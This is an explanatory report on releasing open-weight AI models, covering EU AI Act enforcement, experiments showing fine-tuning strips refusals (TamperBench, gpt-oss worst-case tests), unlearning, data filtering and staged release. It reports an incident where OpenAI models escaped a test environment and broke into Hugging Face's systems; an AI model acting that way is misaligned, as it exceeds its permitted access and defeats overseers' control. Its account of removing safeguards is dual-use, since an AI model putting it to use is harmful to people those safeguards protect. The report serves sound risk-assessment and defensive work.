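A recall order could still have some effect. Businesses that want to stay on good terms with regulators would probably stop using the model, and large hosts might remove it voluntarily. New users would find it harder to get, which matters most if the Commission acts within days of the release. Determined offenders would keep their copies. The threat of a recall is therefore more useful before publication, when it could, for example, persuade a provider to delay a release until it has finished testing.

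### Enforcement since August 2026

Along with the power to fine providers, the Commission gained powers on 2 August 2026 to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require corrective measures, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ceiling is therefore €15 million for any provider with a turnover of €500 million or less, including a small institute, though the Commission promises a proportionate approach and can fine far less. Refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

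Further rules took effect on 10 August. They cover how independent experts evaluate models and how providers can defend themselves before the Commission fines them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Providers of models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. That extension would cover DeepSeek-V3 but not Apertus, which came out a month after the cutoff.

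The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, had found the supervisors very cooperative until then, and reads the requests as a sign that the office now expects the paperwork to be ready.

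Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the EU had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia after hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents had occurred and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

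In the most serious incident, in July, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report that it was unclear whether the Act could be enforced in this case, because it generally exempts testing before release. According to the same report, the AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 staff, little more than one for each company that received a request. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

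An open letter that Uuk summarises in the later newsletter warns that the heaviest duties depend on what providers declare, including how much computation they used. The signatories, among them several civil-society groups and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to verify such claims. They also urge the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations, market removals and fines, which suggests that it had not yet taken those steps by late November. Apertus is easier to verify than most models because its makers published their code and their compute calculation. For a model released only as weights, the Commission can count the parameters but has to ask the provider how long the training lasted.

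The Commission is not publicly known to have sent a request to any university or public research body, or to any company because of an open-weight model. This is weak evidence that it is not pursuing them, because it has not published the full list of recipients. It wrote to companies in Asia, and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the list probably includes at least one of their developers.

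A research group is perhaps more likely to hear from the Commission because of a complaint. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets a business that builds a system on someone else's model report the model's provider for breaking Articles 53 to 55. A start-up that can't find the training-data summary for a university's model could use the channel, even if the model was trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations.

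## Testing whether safeguards survive fine-tuning

When a provider argues that its very large model poses no systemic risk, the European Commission does not count added safeguards in the model's favour. Experiments on open-weight models support that caution. People with fairly modest skills and equipment can usually fine-tune a small or medium-sized model until it stops refusing, and no known defence reliably prevents this. Defences differ in tamper resistance, which is how much effort it takes to remove a model's safeguards once its weights are public. A releaser can measure this before publication, and can also test what the model could do without its safeguards.

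### Why refusals come off

A language model picks up its knowledge during the long first phase of training. Refusal training comes later and is much shorter. The developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals and adjusts the weights until a refusal becomes the most likely reply. This changes how the model responds, but doesn't require it to lose anything it has learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study that compared the result to a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath.

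Further fine-tuning fits new examples by adjusting the same weights that produce a model's refusals. If those examples reward compliance, the model refuses less often but can still use what it knows. Harmless examples can also weaken safeguards by accident, because they don't reward the model for continuing to refuse.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that once one person has modified a model, the copy can spread to many users who could not have made it themselves. Whoever uploads such a copy may take on legal duties. People have already published numerous models fine-tuned for harmful tasks or to disable safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Tse and colleagues add that the largest models are a partial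 exception, since few people have the computers and expertise to fine-tune them.

### TamperBench

Researchers used to test tamper resistance in so many different ways that nobody could compare the results. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied one set of tests to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, none with more than about 8 billion parameters. Other researchers had made five of these models by hardening a single Llama model against tampering.

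The team tried nine kinds of tampering on each model. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless material, to imitate accidents. Six fine-tuned it on harmful material, and the ninth altered its internal signals while it was running. For each combination of model and method, a program searched through 40 variations for the most harmful result.

An AI grader scored the answers to harmful requests on the StrongREJECT scale, from 0 for a refusal or useless reply to 1 for a specific and convincing one. The team counted a result only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, the search sometimes produced models that agreed to everything but had become incompetent. Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score, for instance, fell from 59% to 18%.

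| Models and tampering | Harmfulness afterwards (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| All 21 models, worst result for each | Above 0.74 |
| Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, worst result for each | 0.86 to 0.90 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average over malicious methods | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average over harmless fine-tuning | 0.35 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, one malicious method | 0.93 |

Every model failed against at least one method. The last row comes from a smaller follow-up, in which the 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.83 under the same method, so model size gave no protection.

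The scores depend somewhat on the grader. A second grader gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a malicious average of 0.76 instead of 0.85. The scores also don't measure whether an answer would help anyone cause real harm, since an answer can be specific and convincing but still wrong.

### What a test of the published version misses

Developers often report how frequently a released model refuses harmful requests. TamperBench shows that this rate is a poor predictor of how the model behaves after tampering. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 for harmfulness before tampering and its base version scored 0.31, but both scored between 0.86 and 0.90 after the worst tampering.

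The HarmBench figures for Apertus have the same limitation. They are useful to a firm that plans to run the Instruct model unchanged, but they don't describe the model a malicious user would run.

The contrast is even sharper for gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested it on questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI fine-tuned it, it scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. The first result alone might have suggested that the model knew nothing dangerous.

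### Tamper-resistant training

One defence is to simulate attacks during training. A program simulates fine-tuning the model for harm, measures how well the attack works, and adjusts the weights so that the same attack would achieve less. TAR is the best-known method of this kind.

Hossain and colleagues tested a Llama model that TAR's own developers had hardened. Its worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, one of the few improvements they found. However, it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, against roughly 45% without the defence. Some of that loss came from failing to answer in the required format, but a more forgiving grader raised the score only to 24%. TAR did much better on the second harmfulness grader, averaging 0.41 against 0.76 without the defence. Part of that gain may come from the model's loss of general ability, which probably also makes its harmful answers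 less competent.

The team then applied each of seven defences, including TAR, to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. After the team tuned a method called Booster for a deliberately weakened attack, it cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the strong version of the same attack, no configuration of Booster or a variant of TAR brought the score below 0.82. Defences like these may help against careless adaptation, but a releaser shouldn't count on them against a determined person.

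Releasers should also be wary of a defence's published results. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found inventors often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, where each step is one small update to the weights. When other teams attacked the same kinds of defence, the best lasted several hundred steps.

### Unlearning

Unlearning targets a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject. The developer trains the finished model to respond as if it had never been trained on that subject, while keeping its other abilities. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) states the usual standard for success, which is that the model should behave like one retrained from scratch without the material.

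Most methods don't meet that standard once someone resumes training. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities of a model treated with one common method. It also describes research concluding that unlearning mostly hides knowledge, much as refusal training does. Some treated models also give worse answers whenever an innocent question contains a word from the forbidden subject, which might affect a student asking about vaccines.

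*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) offers an explanation for why fine-tuning can undo unlearning, and a possible remedy. Fine-tuning follows gradients, the directions of change that reduce a model's error. Ordinary unlearning suppresses the model's answers but can leave those gradients intact, so new training quickly restores the capability. The proposed method tries to block these gradients before release, so that training on the forbidden subject makes little progress. The paper's own experiments support the idea, but given the record of earlier defences, it would be more persuasive if outside researchers tried to break the method and failed.

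### Filtering the training data

A model that never reads the dangerous material has no hidden knowledge of it to uncover. O'Brien and colleagues, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons, and measured that knowledge with questions on harmless but closely related science.

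The filter had two stages. A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. This step took very little computation and let through more than 90% of the text. A small classifier then checked the flagged documents and removed those it classified as dangerous. The stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, over 8% of the total.

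The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about the dangerous subject that gave no answer options to compare, they scored no better than chance. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what the best defences applied after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material.

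The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 processors, or 2,900 processor-hours, which was less than 1% of the computation used for training. The Apertus training text was about 27 times as long, so the same filter would have needed roughly 79,000 processor-hours, still under 1% of the more than 10 million the project used. A multilingual model would also need word lists and classifiers that work in its other languages.

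Filtering has limits that more computation won't fix. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, so the two defences complement each other, but no combination withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. That fits the case of Stable Diffusion, which specialists thought could produce abuse images by combining things it had learned from lawful pictures.

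The team admits that 10,000 steps is not many, because anyone who can run a hundred can probably run more. It expects good training material to be harder to obtain. Its experiments used a public collection of documents and test questions that cost over $200,000 to make, though the collection also covers other subjects. Truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. This is a plausible obstacle for an amateur but would matter much less to a state laboratory.

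In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) at EPFL built on filtering by also regularly pushing a model's weights away from the unwanted subject during training. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for that subject. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as one trained on filtered text alone. It is not yet known whether this holds for a model of Apertus's size.

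Filtering is also the usual safeguard in models that work with biological sequences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites Evo 2, whose developers filtered out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms. The paper notes that nobody had tested how well such filtering resists tampering in these models, and sets out to measure how much computation it takes to recover the missing ability.

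### Withholding parts of a model

A filtered model can't help a vaccine researcher who needs the knowledge that was removed. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to keep such knowledge in separate, removable modules. During training, text on a subject such as virology or cybersecurity mainly changed the module for that subject. A developer could then delete a module before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for trusted users. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, a model with a module deleted behaved much like one trained on filtered data.

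*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related method that assigns the unwanted knowledge to particular parameters. The method held up better than filtering when dangerous text was mislabelled, and it resisted malicious fine-tuning, but it made training less efficient. Both methods have to be in place before training begins, so neither can protect a model that has already been trained. The developer also has to keep the withheld part of the model secure, because a leak like LLaMA's would undo the protection.

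Other schemes release a whole model but try to keep its original weights secret. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) discusses TaylorMLP, which replaces some of the weights with other numbers that give the same outputs, and lets the developer slow the model down. TaylorMLP doesn't prevent dangerous answers that the model already gives, and the original weights stay secret only until someone works out how to recover them.

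### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI assumed that its safeguards would fail and tested what would follow. Before releasing the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 120 billion parameters, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. They imagined an adversary with strong technical skills and perhaps several million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They kept the fine-tuned versions private.

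OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions behind the release decision. The first was whether fine-tuning could bring the model to "High" capability, OpenAI's internal danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful extra help in creating known threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

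Fine-tuning easily cut the model's refusal rate to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. In biology, the fine-tuned model improved substantially but beat o3, a closed OpenAI model below the High level, on only one of four internal tests, by a single point. It couldn't match human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests, on which the model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1.

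Fine-tuning gpt-oss for cyberattacks achieved little. The fine-tuned model did slightly better in professional hacking contests, but within the margin of error. In simulated networks, neither it nor o3 completed any attack without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached the High capability level in biology or cybersecurity. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as the released gpt-oss.

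These results justify more confidence than refusal rates would, because OpenAI tested something close to what a capable attacker would build. The comparison with other open models was also cautious in one respect, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models for harm and so probably overstated how much gpt-oss added.

The researchers could not rule out that someone else would do better. Their training material was limited, their tools were fairly simple, and they did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Most tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous work, and some had wide margins of error. OpenAI also chose the danger level, ran most of the tests and decided whether its own product had passed. The outside tests were more favourable to the fine-tuned model than OpenAI's own, which is a good reason to include them.

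Wallace and colleagues raise a further problem with judging releases by marginal risk. If each developer adds only a little risk to what is already available, a series of acceptable releases can add up to a level of risk that nobody would have accepted in one step.

The study also suggests that partial filtering may have little effect. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as a similar one trained without that reduction. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything their filter caught, which may be why they saw a much larger effect.

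### Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and published the weights in November. When British and American government testers asked the previous model, Kimi K3, to attempt cyberattacks, its safeguards did not stop it, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from its new Kimi model's training text and practice tasks, while trying to preserve general coding skill. The company said it aimed not to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

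| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the filtering | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open-weight rival | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |

The filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the unfiltered version had gained 57.2 percentage points on its predecessor, and the filtering removed only 9.5 of them, about a sixth. The released model is therefore still far better at this kind of work than its predecessor. The filtering probably had a limited effect because finding flaws in software draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

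Because the test is unpublished, its most informative result is the comparison between the two versions of K3.1 Pro. Any peculiarity of the test should affect both versions in much the same way, while the absolute scores mean less to someone who can't see how hard the tasks are. Maier (2026) observed in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had published a launch post and not a technical report, and that nobody outside the company could check the numbers before the weights came out. Outsiders can now test the released model, but they would need the unfiltered version to repeat the comparison.

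The figures also don't show whether the safeguards resist tampering, since they describe the model before anyone has fine-tuned it. Maier writes that K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the filtering could only limit what Moonshot added to the base model's existing knowledge. That protection is weaker than the one O'Brien and colleagues tested, and someone might recover the lost points with fairly little fine-tuning.

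The UK's AI Security Institute has since tested the model and reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model released in June 2026, on three new simulated networks. No open-weight model had reached that level before. This doesn't contradict Moonshot's stated aim, because better closed models exist, but the aim still allowed a considerable advance in what anyone can download.

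### A procedure for a university group

A university can't copy OpenAI's study, but it can answer the same questions on a smaller scale. Before training, when it can still filter the training data, it should list the few kinds of severe harm its model might plausibly assist and write down what result for each would stop the release. A group that sets the limit after seeing the scores will be tempted to set it just above them. Tse and colleagues recommend stricter limits for open weights than for closed models, since the developer can't add protections later.

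Once the model is trained, the group should test it in the form it plans to publish, then after the kind of fine-tuning users are likely to do, and finally after a serious attempt to remove the safeguards. Each time, it should measure both whether the model agrees to help with harmful tasks and whether it can, because a model that agrees but can't is much less dangerous. It should run the same ability tests on the best open models already available. The group should keep the altered copies on secured machines and never share them outside the group, and its published report should give the results without instructions for removing the safeguards. A dated record of this work may also matter if a court later asks what harm was foreseeable.

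The computing cost is manageable. O'Brien and colleagues attacked a model with 6.9 billion parameters in about 17 hours on two processors, or 34 processor-hours. A similar run on the larger Apertus model would take about ten times as long. At an assumed price of $4 per processor-hour, one run would cost about $1,400 and 40 runs about $55,000. Those 40 runs would have used around 0.1% of the processor time spent on the Apertus project. Expert time will probably cost more, especially if the group has to write new tests.

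A research group releasing a model can get help with this testing. Hossain and colleagues, a team that includes researchers at several universities and the nonprofit FAR.AI, have published TamperBench as a free toolkit. SecureBio has experience with biology tests. The British and American government institutes also test open models, though they are likely to prioritize the most capable ones. At the least, the group should ask a colleague who did not build the model to attack it, and a specialist in the dangerous subject to judge the answers.

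The decision to release a model should depend on what the model can do once altered. The loss of refusals shouldn't by itself stop a release, because that rule would have blocked every model in TamperBench, including many that add almost nothing to what people can already do.

| Result for the altered model | Decision |
|---|---|
| Below the danger limit, even allowing for error | Publish, and warn users if ordinary fine-tuning weakens the safeguards |
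| Above the limit, and more capable than existing open models | Do not publish the weights |
| Above the limit, but no more capable than existing open models | Hold the release until outside experts have judged the added risk |
| Too uncertain to place | Delay and test further |

The third row is the hardest case. Refusing to publish may achieve little if an equally dangerous model can already be downloaded, but approving release in every such case leads to the gradual escalation that Wallace and colleagues describe. An outside judgement is valuable because the group that spent years on the model will want to release it.

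Most university language models would probably fall in the first row, as Apertus would have if it was two years behind the best American models. But size is a poor guide to how dangerous a specialised model is. A small model of viral proteins might fail every general test and still be the world's best tool for one dangerous task, so a biology group should ask for outside advice even if its model is tiny by the AI Act's standards.

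## Choosing the stages and conditions of release

A group that has tested its model and judged it safe enough to publish still has to decide how to release it. It can put everything online in one day or use a staged release, widening access in steps with a check before each one. It can also make the release conditional, for example by publishing the weights only if the model passes a test or only to people who accept certain terms. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model later but can't undo an open release. That is a reason to start with narrow access, but a step is worth the delay only if the releaser learns something from it and is prepared to stop.

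### From internal use to full download

| Option | What the releaser can learn before going further | What it can still reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | What the model can do with and without its safeguards | Everything, unless someone steals the weights |
| Vetted researchers | Faults and attacks that the developers missed | Access to its own computers, but not copies it has handed over |
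| Hosted access first | What ordinary users ask for, and which jailbreaks they find | Access, filters and the model itself, but not answers people already have |
| Smaller version first | How people modify and misuse a weaker model | The plan to publish the larger one |
| Delayed weights | Whatever anyone tests during the delay | The publication date |
| Licence conditions | Who accepted the terms, if it keeps a register | The terms of future versions |
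| Full release | What outsiders choose to report | Only its own download page and services |

The biggest step is from letting people use the model on the releaser's computers to letting anyone download a copy. Once ten laboratories have the weights, one leak is enough to give them to everybody, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. Vetted researchers should therefore work on the releaser's computers where possible, with permission to fine-tune the model. Tse and colleagues want auditors of open-weight models to have that kind of full access, because testing a model only by asking it questions can miss the worst that a modified version could do.

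Hosted access shows what many people do with a model, but little about what someone could turn the weights into. Releasing a smaller version shows how people modify it, but the results may not carry over to the larger one. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards affects dangerous abilities more in larger models, so good behaviour by a small model is weak evidence about a large one. Delaying release provides information only if somebody uses the time to test the model.

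In the EU, the order of the release stages also has legal effects. Offering a general-purpose model through a website can place it on the market before anyone can download it. The releaser can't claim the open-source exemption while the weights are private, so a university that opens a public chat service in March and publishes the weights in June may have to meet the full documentation requirements between those dates. Sharing the model only with research partners is safer, since the research exemption probably covers that.

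### GPT-2, the first well-known staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version in case people used it to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It published a small version instead and larger ones over the next nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, states that the stages were meant to allow time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

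Partners at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from three of the four versions.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | No score given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The last step added only 0.19 points, which made OpenAI more inclined to take it. Four research organisations had received the full model early under a legal agreement. One of them, a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute, showed that people could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

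OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but concluded that this was not accurate enough to use alone. For example, if a website received 100,000 posts, 1,000 of them machine-written, and the detector was wrong about 5% of each kind, it would flag 950 machine-written posts and 4,950 human ones. About five in six flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. At 99.9%, the detector would flag 999 machine-written posts and 99 human ones.

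Many machine-learning researchers disliked the approach. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they accused OpenAI of creating hype and making its work harder to replicate and check. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised the gradual process but told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had also staged the release of a similar model, Grover.

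Replication was the more serious difficulty. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. One independent researcher announced that he would publish his copy despite OpenAI's plan, then changed his mind after talking to the company and others. The plan held partly because he and others who could have released a copy chose not to.

By November other developers had released larger language models, so withholding the last version would have achieved little. OpenAI had kept to its schedule mainly to give others a complete example to study. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse", which is reassuring about the smaller versions but is weaker evidence that staging works as a safeguard, because none of them turned out to be dangerous enough to test it. The useful results of those nine months were the partners' studies and the detector, which OpenAI got because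 it had arranged for people to produce them.

### Eleven days with Kimi K3

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its British counterpart tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. CAISI (2026) published the joint results on 23 July, four days before the weights were due.

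In one test, K3 had to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. It scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at such work, scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, which the best closed models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders and was designed to be beatable, so a well-run company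 would be a harder target.

These results were useful to have before the weights came out, but the testers ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. CAISI based its estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on the browser test alone. AISI, the British institute, planned to run its standard tests on K3 once the weights were public, when it would be too late to withhold the weights in response to the results.

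The assessment describes no agreement that Moonshot would wait if the results were bad. Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed. The gap before release gave defenders a warning and perhaps served as marketing for Moonshot, but there is no sign that it worked as a check on the release. For it to do so, Moonshot would have had to say beforehand which result would stop the release.

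Z.AI came closer with GLM-5.3 in August. Tse and colleagues describe how the company, citing the risk of misuse, first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access through a hosted service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI employees helped write that description, so it would be more credible if the partners had published their findings.

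### The framework of November 2026, step by step

In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse and colleagues try to turn such practices into a procedure. The framework covers only open-weight models near the frontier in dangerous subjects, which excludes nearly every university release, but a small group can use the same sequence of steps.

The developer first lists the ways its model could cause harm, through misuse or by accident. It then sets two kinds of threshold. Red lines mark outcomes it must not accept, such as meaningful help with a biological attack, and yellow lines are early warnings. It decides where the lines fall by considering where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it would enable them to do, and how well society could withstand the harm. For example, the same model is safer to publish if hospitals patch their software faster.

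The framework distinguishes four groups that might misuse the model, from ordinary users who copy published tricks to well-funded organisations with resources like the developer's. But it warns against judging each group separately, because the skilled groups can share their altered copies of the model with the rest.

Before training, the developer forecasts how dangerous the model would be without safeguards. Before release, the developer attacks the model with methods such as fine-tuning it, editing its weights and merging it with other models, then compares the result with tools people already have. The developer has to test again after any material change, including giving the model new abilities to use software or switching from hosted access to releasing the weights.

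The amount of testing depends on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them needs an outside audit and the most intensive evaluation, one that equals them needs standard tests, and one well below them needs only simplified tests. This saves small groups a lot of work, but a model with a fixed ability to hack into hospitals' computer systems would face lighter testing as the best closed models improved, even if those systems had become no harder to attack.

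The developer then places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk stays broadly acceptable even if someone maliciously modifies the model, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release, for instance by using a hosted service or limiting downloads to approved users. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

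After release, the developer keeps a channel open for reports, studies misuse of its own hosted service for clues about how people use downloaded copies, and watches for modified versions on public sites. It shares warnings with other developers and the sites that host models. If new evidence moves a published model into the red zone, the developer can't move it back and must rely on hosts and defenders to limit the damage.

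The yellow zone is the weakest part of the framework. The controls that make its risk tolerable stop working once anyone can download the weights, so a staged release that always ends in full release only postpones the problem. Staging makes sense if the stages can show that the risk was smaller than feared, or if someone reduces the risk in the meantime. The framework also gives no numbers for weighing its four considerations and relies on a "holistic judgment", which a developer eager to publish could make in its own favour.

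### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

Comparing a model with existing tools measures its marginal risk, and the argument for doing so is strong. Withholding a model when an equally capable one is already public protects nobody and deprives researchers and small firms of its benefits. For example, a chatbot that can explain how to pick a lock adds no risk if library books already explain it.

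However, the answer depends heavily on which model the release is compared with. In Moonshot's own hacking test, Kimi K3.1 Pro did far better than Kimi K3 but slightly worse than an open rival from DeepSeek, so the release was a large step up from Moonshot's previous model but added nothing beyond what DeepSeek's could do.

Comparing each release with the last one also allows the gradual escalation that Wallace and colleagues warned of. Suppose every developer may exceed the best existing open model by *d* points. After *n* releases, a starting score of *s* can have risen to

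*s* + *n* × *d*.

K3 beat GLM-5.2 by 8 points on the browser test. Six more gains of that size would take open models from K3's 32% to 80%, without any developer adding more than 8 points. OpenAI reasoned about GPT-2 in a similar way, comparing the last version with the one before it. The last version scored only 0.19 points higher for credibility than the previous one, but 0.84 points higher than the one released in May.

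Tse and colleagues ask developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time. A danger limit set in advance is a firmer remedy, because the first developer to cross it can't excuse itself by saying that others already have.

Test scores also may not show a change in who can use a capability. AISI compared models on tasks that both could solve every time. Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, which cost $0.28. An open model that only equals a closed one may therefore add considerable risk, because it can be much cheaper to use and nobody can close the user's account.

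### What a delay buys

AISI described the four-to-seven-month lag between closed and open models' hacking abilities as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. It would not predict whether open models would catch up with closed models' unusually large jump in April. Judging by K3.1 Pro's later results on the institute's new simulated networks, open models seem to have kept pace.

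A single developer has much less control over that window than readers might infer from the estimate. Withholding weights helps only until the developer releases them or somebody else publishes an equally capable model, whichever comes first. Z.AI published GLM-5.2 on 13 June, and Moonshot's deadline for the stronger K3 was 27 July. If Z.AI had withheld its weights for six months, the benefit would have lasted about six weeks.

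The value of a six-week delay depends on what defenders do in that time. Suppose they repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every three months. In 11 days, the length of K3's hosted stage, they would repair about 8%. In six weeks they would repair 28%, and in six months 75%. The speed of repair matters as much as the length of the delay, so a developer should give security teams early access instead of just waiting. It could also end the delay when those teams have fixed the flaws its model can exploit, rather than on a date chosen for a product launch.

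Delaying the release of a model as far behind the frontier as the first Apertus would not have helped defenders. Attackers could already use other open models that were better at anything it could do for them.

### Who should decide

So far, developers have mostly made these choices alone. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company could judge a model too dangerous for open release while another published an equivalent one after minimal testing. The Trump administration set up a voluntary review of frontier models in 2026. But Hess (2026) writes in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that American open-weight models are reportedly exempt and that the White House had no plans to publish the review's framework.

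The technology industry had campaigned against restrictions. The signatories of Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), conceded that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, and that defenders need models of comparable ability that they can inspect and run themselves. They added that closed models can fail too, and that if a few companies hold all the best models, each company is a single point of failure. OpenAI's closed models had broken into Hugging Face that month, which lends some support to their point about closed models.

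More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. They included Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, but not Anthropic, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted in July. Many signatories earn money from open models or the computers that run them, but that doesn't make their argument wrong.

The letter's "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" are aimed at people who unlawfully extract value from closed models, although the letter is often read as calling for targeted rules on open models. On the release of weights, the signatories ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is sensible for a product that a company can withdraw, but harm from weights may be demonstrated only after their release, when the developer can no longer prevent it.

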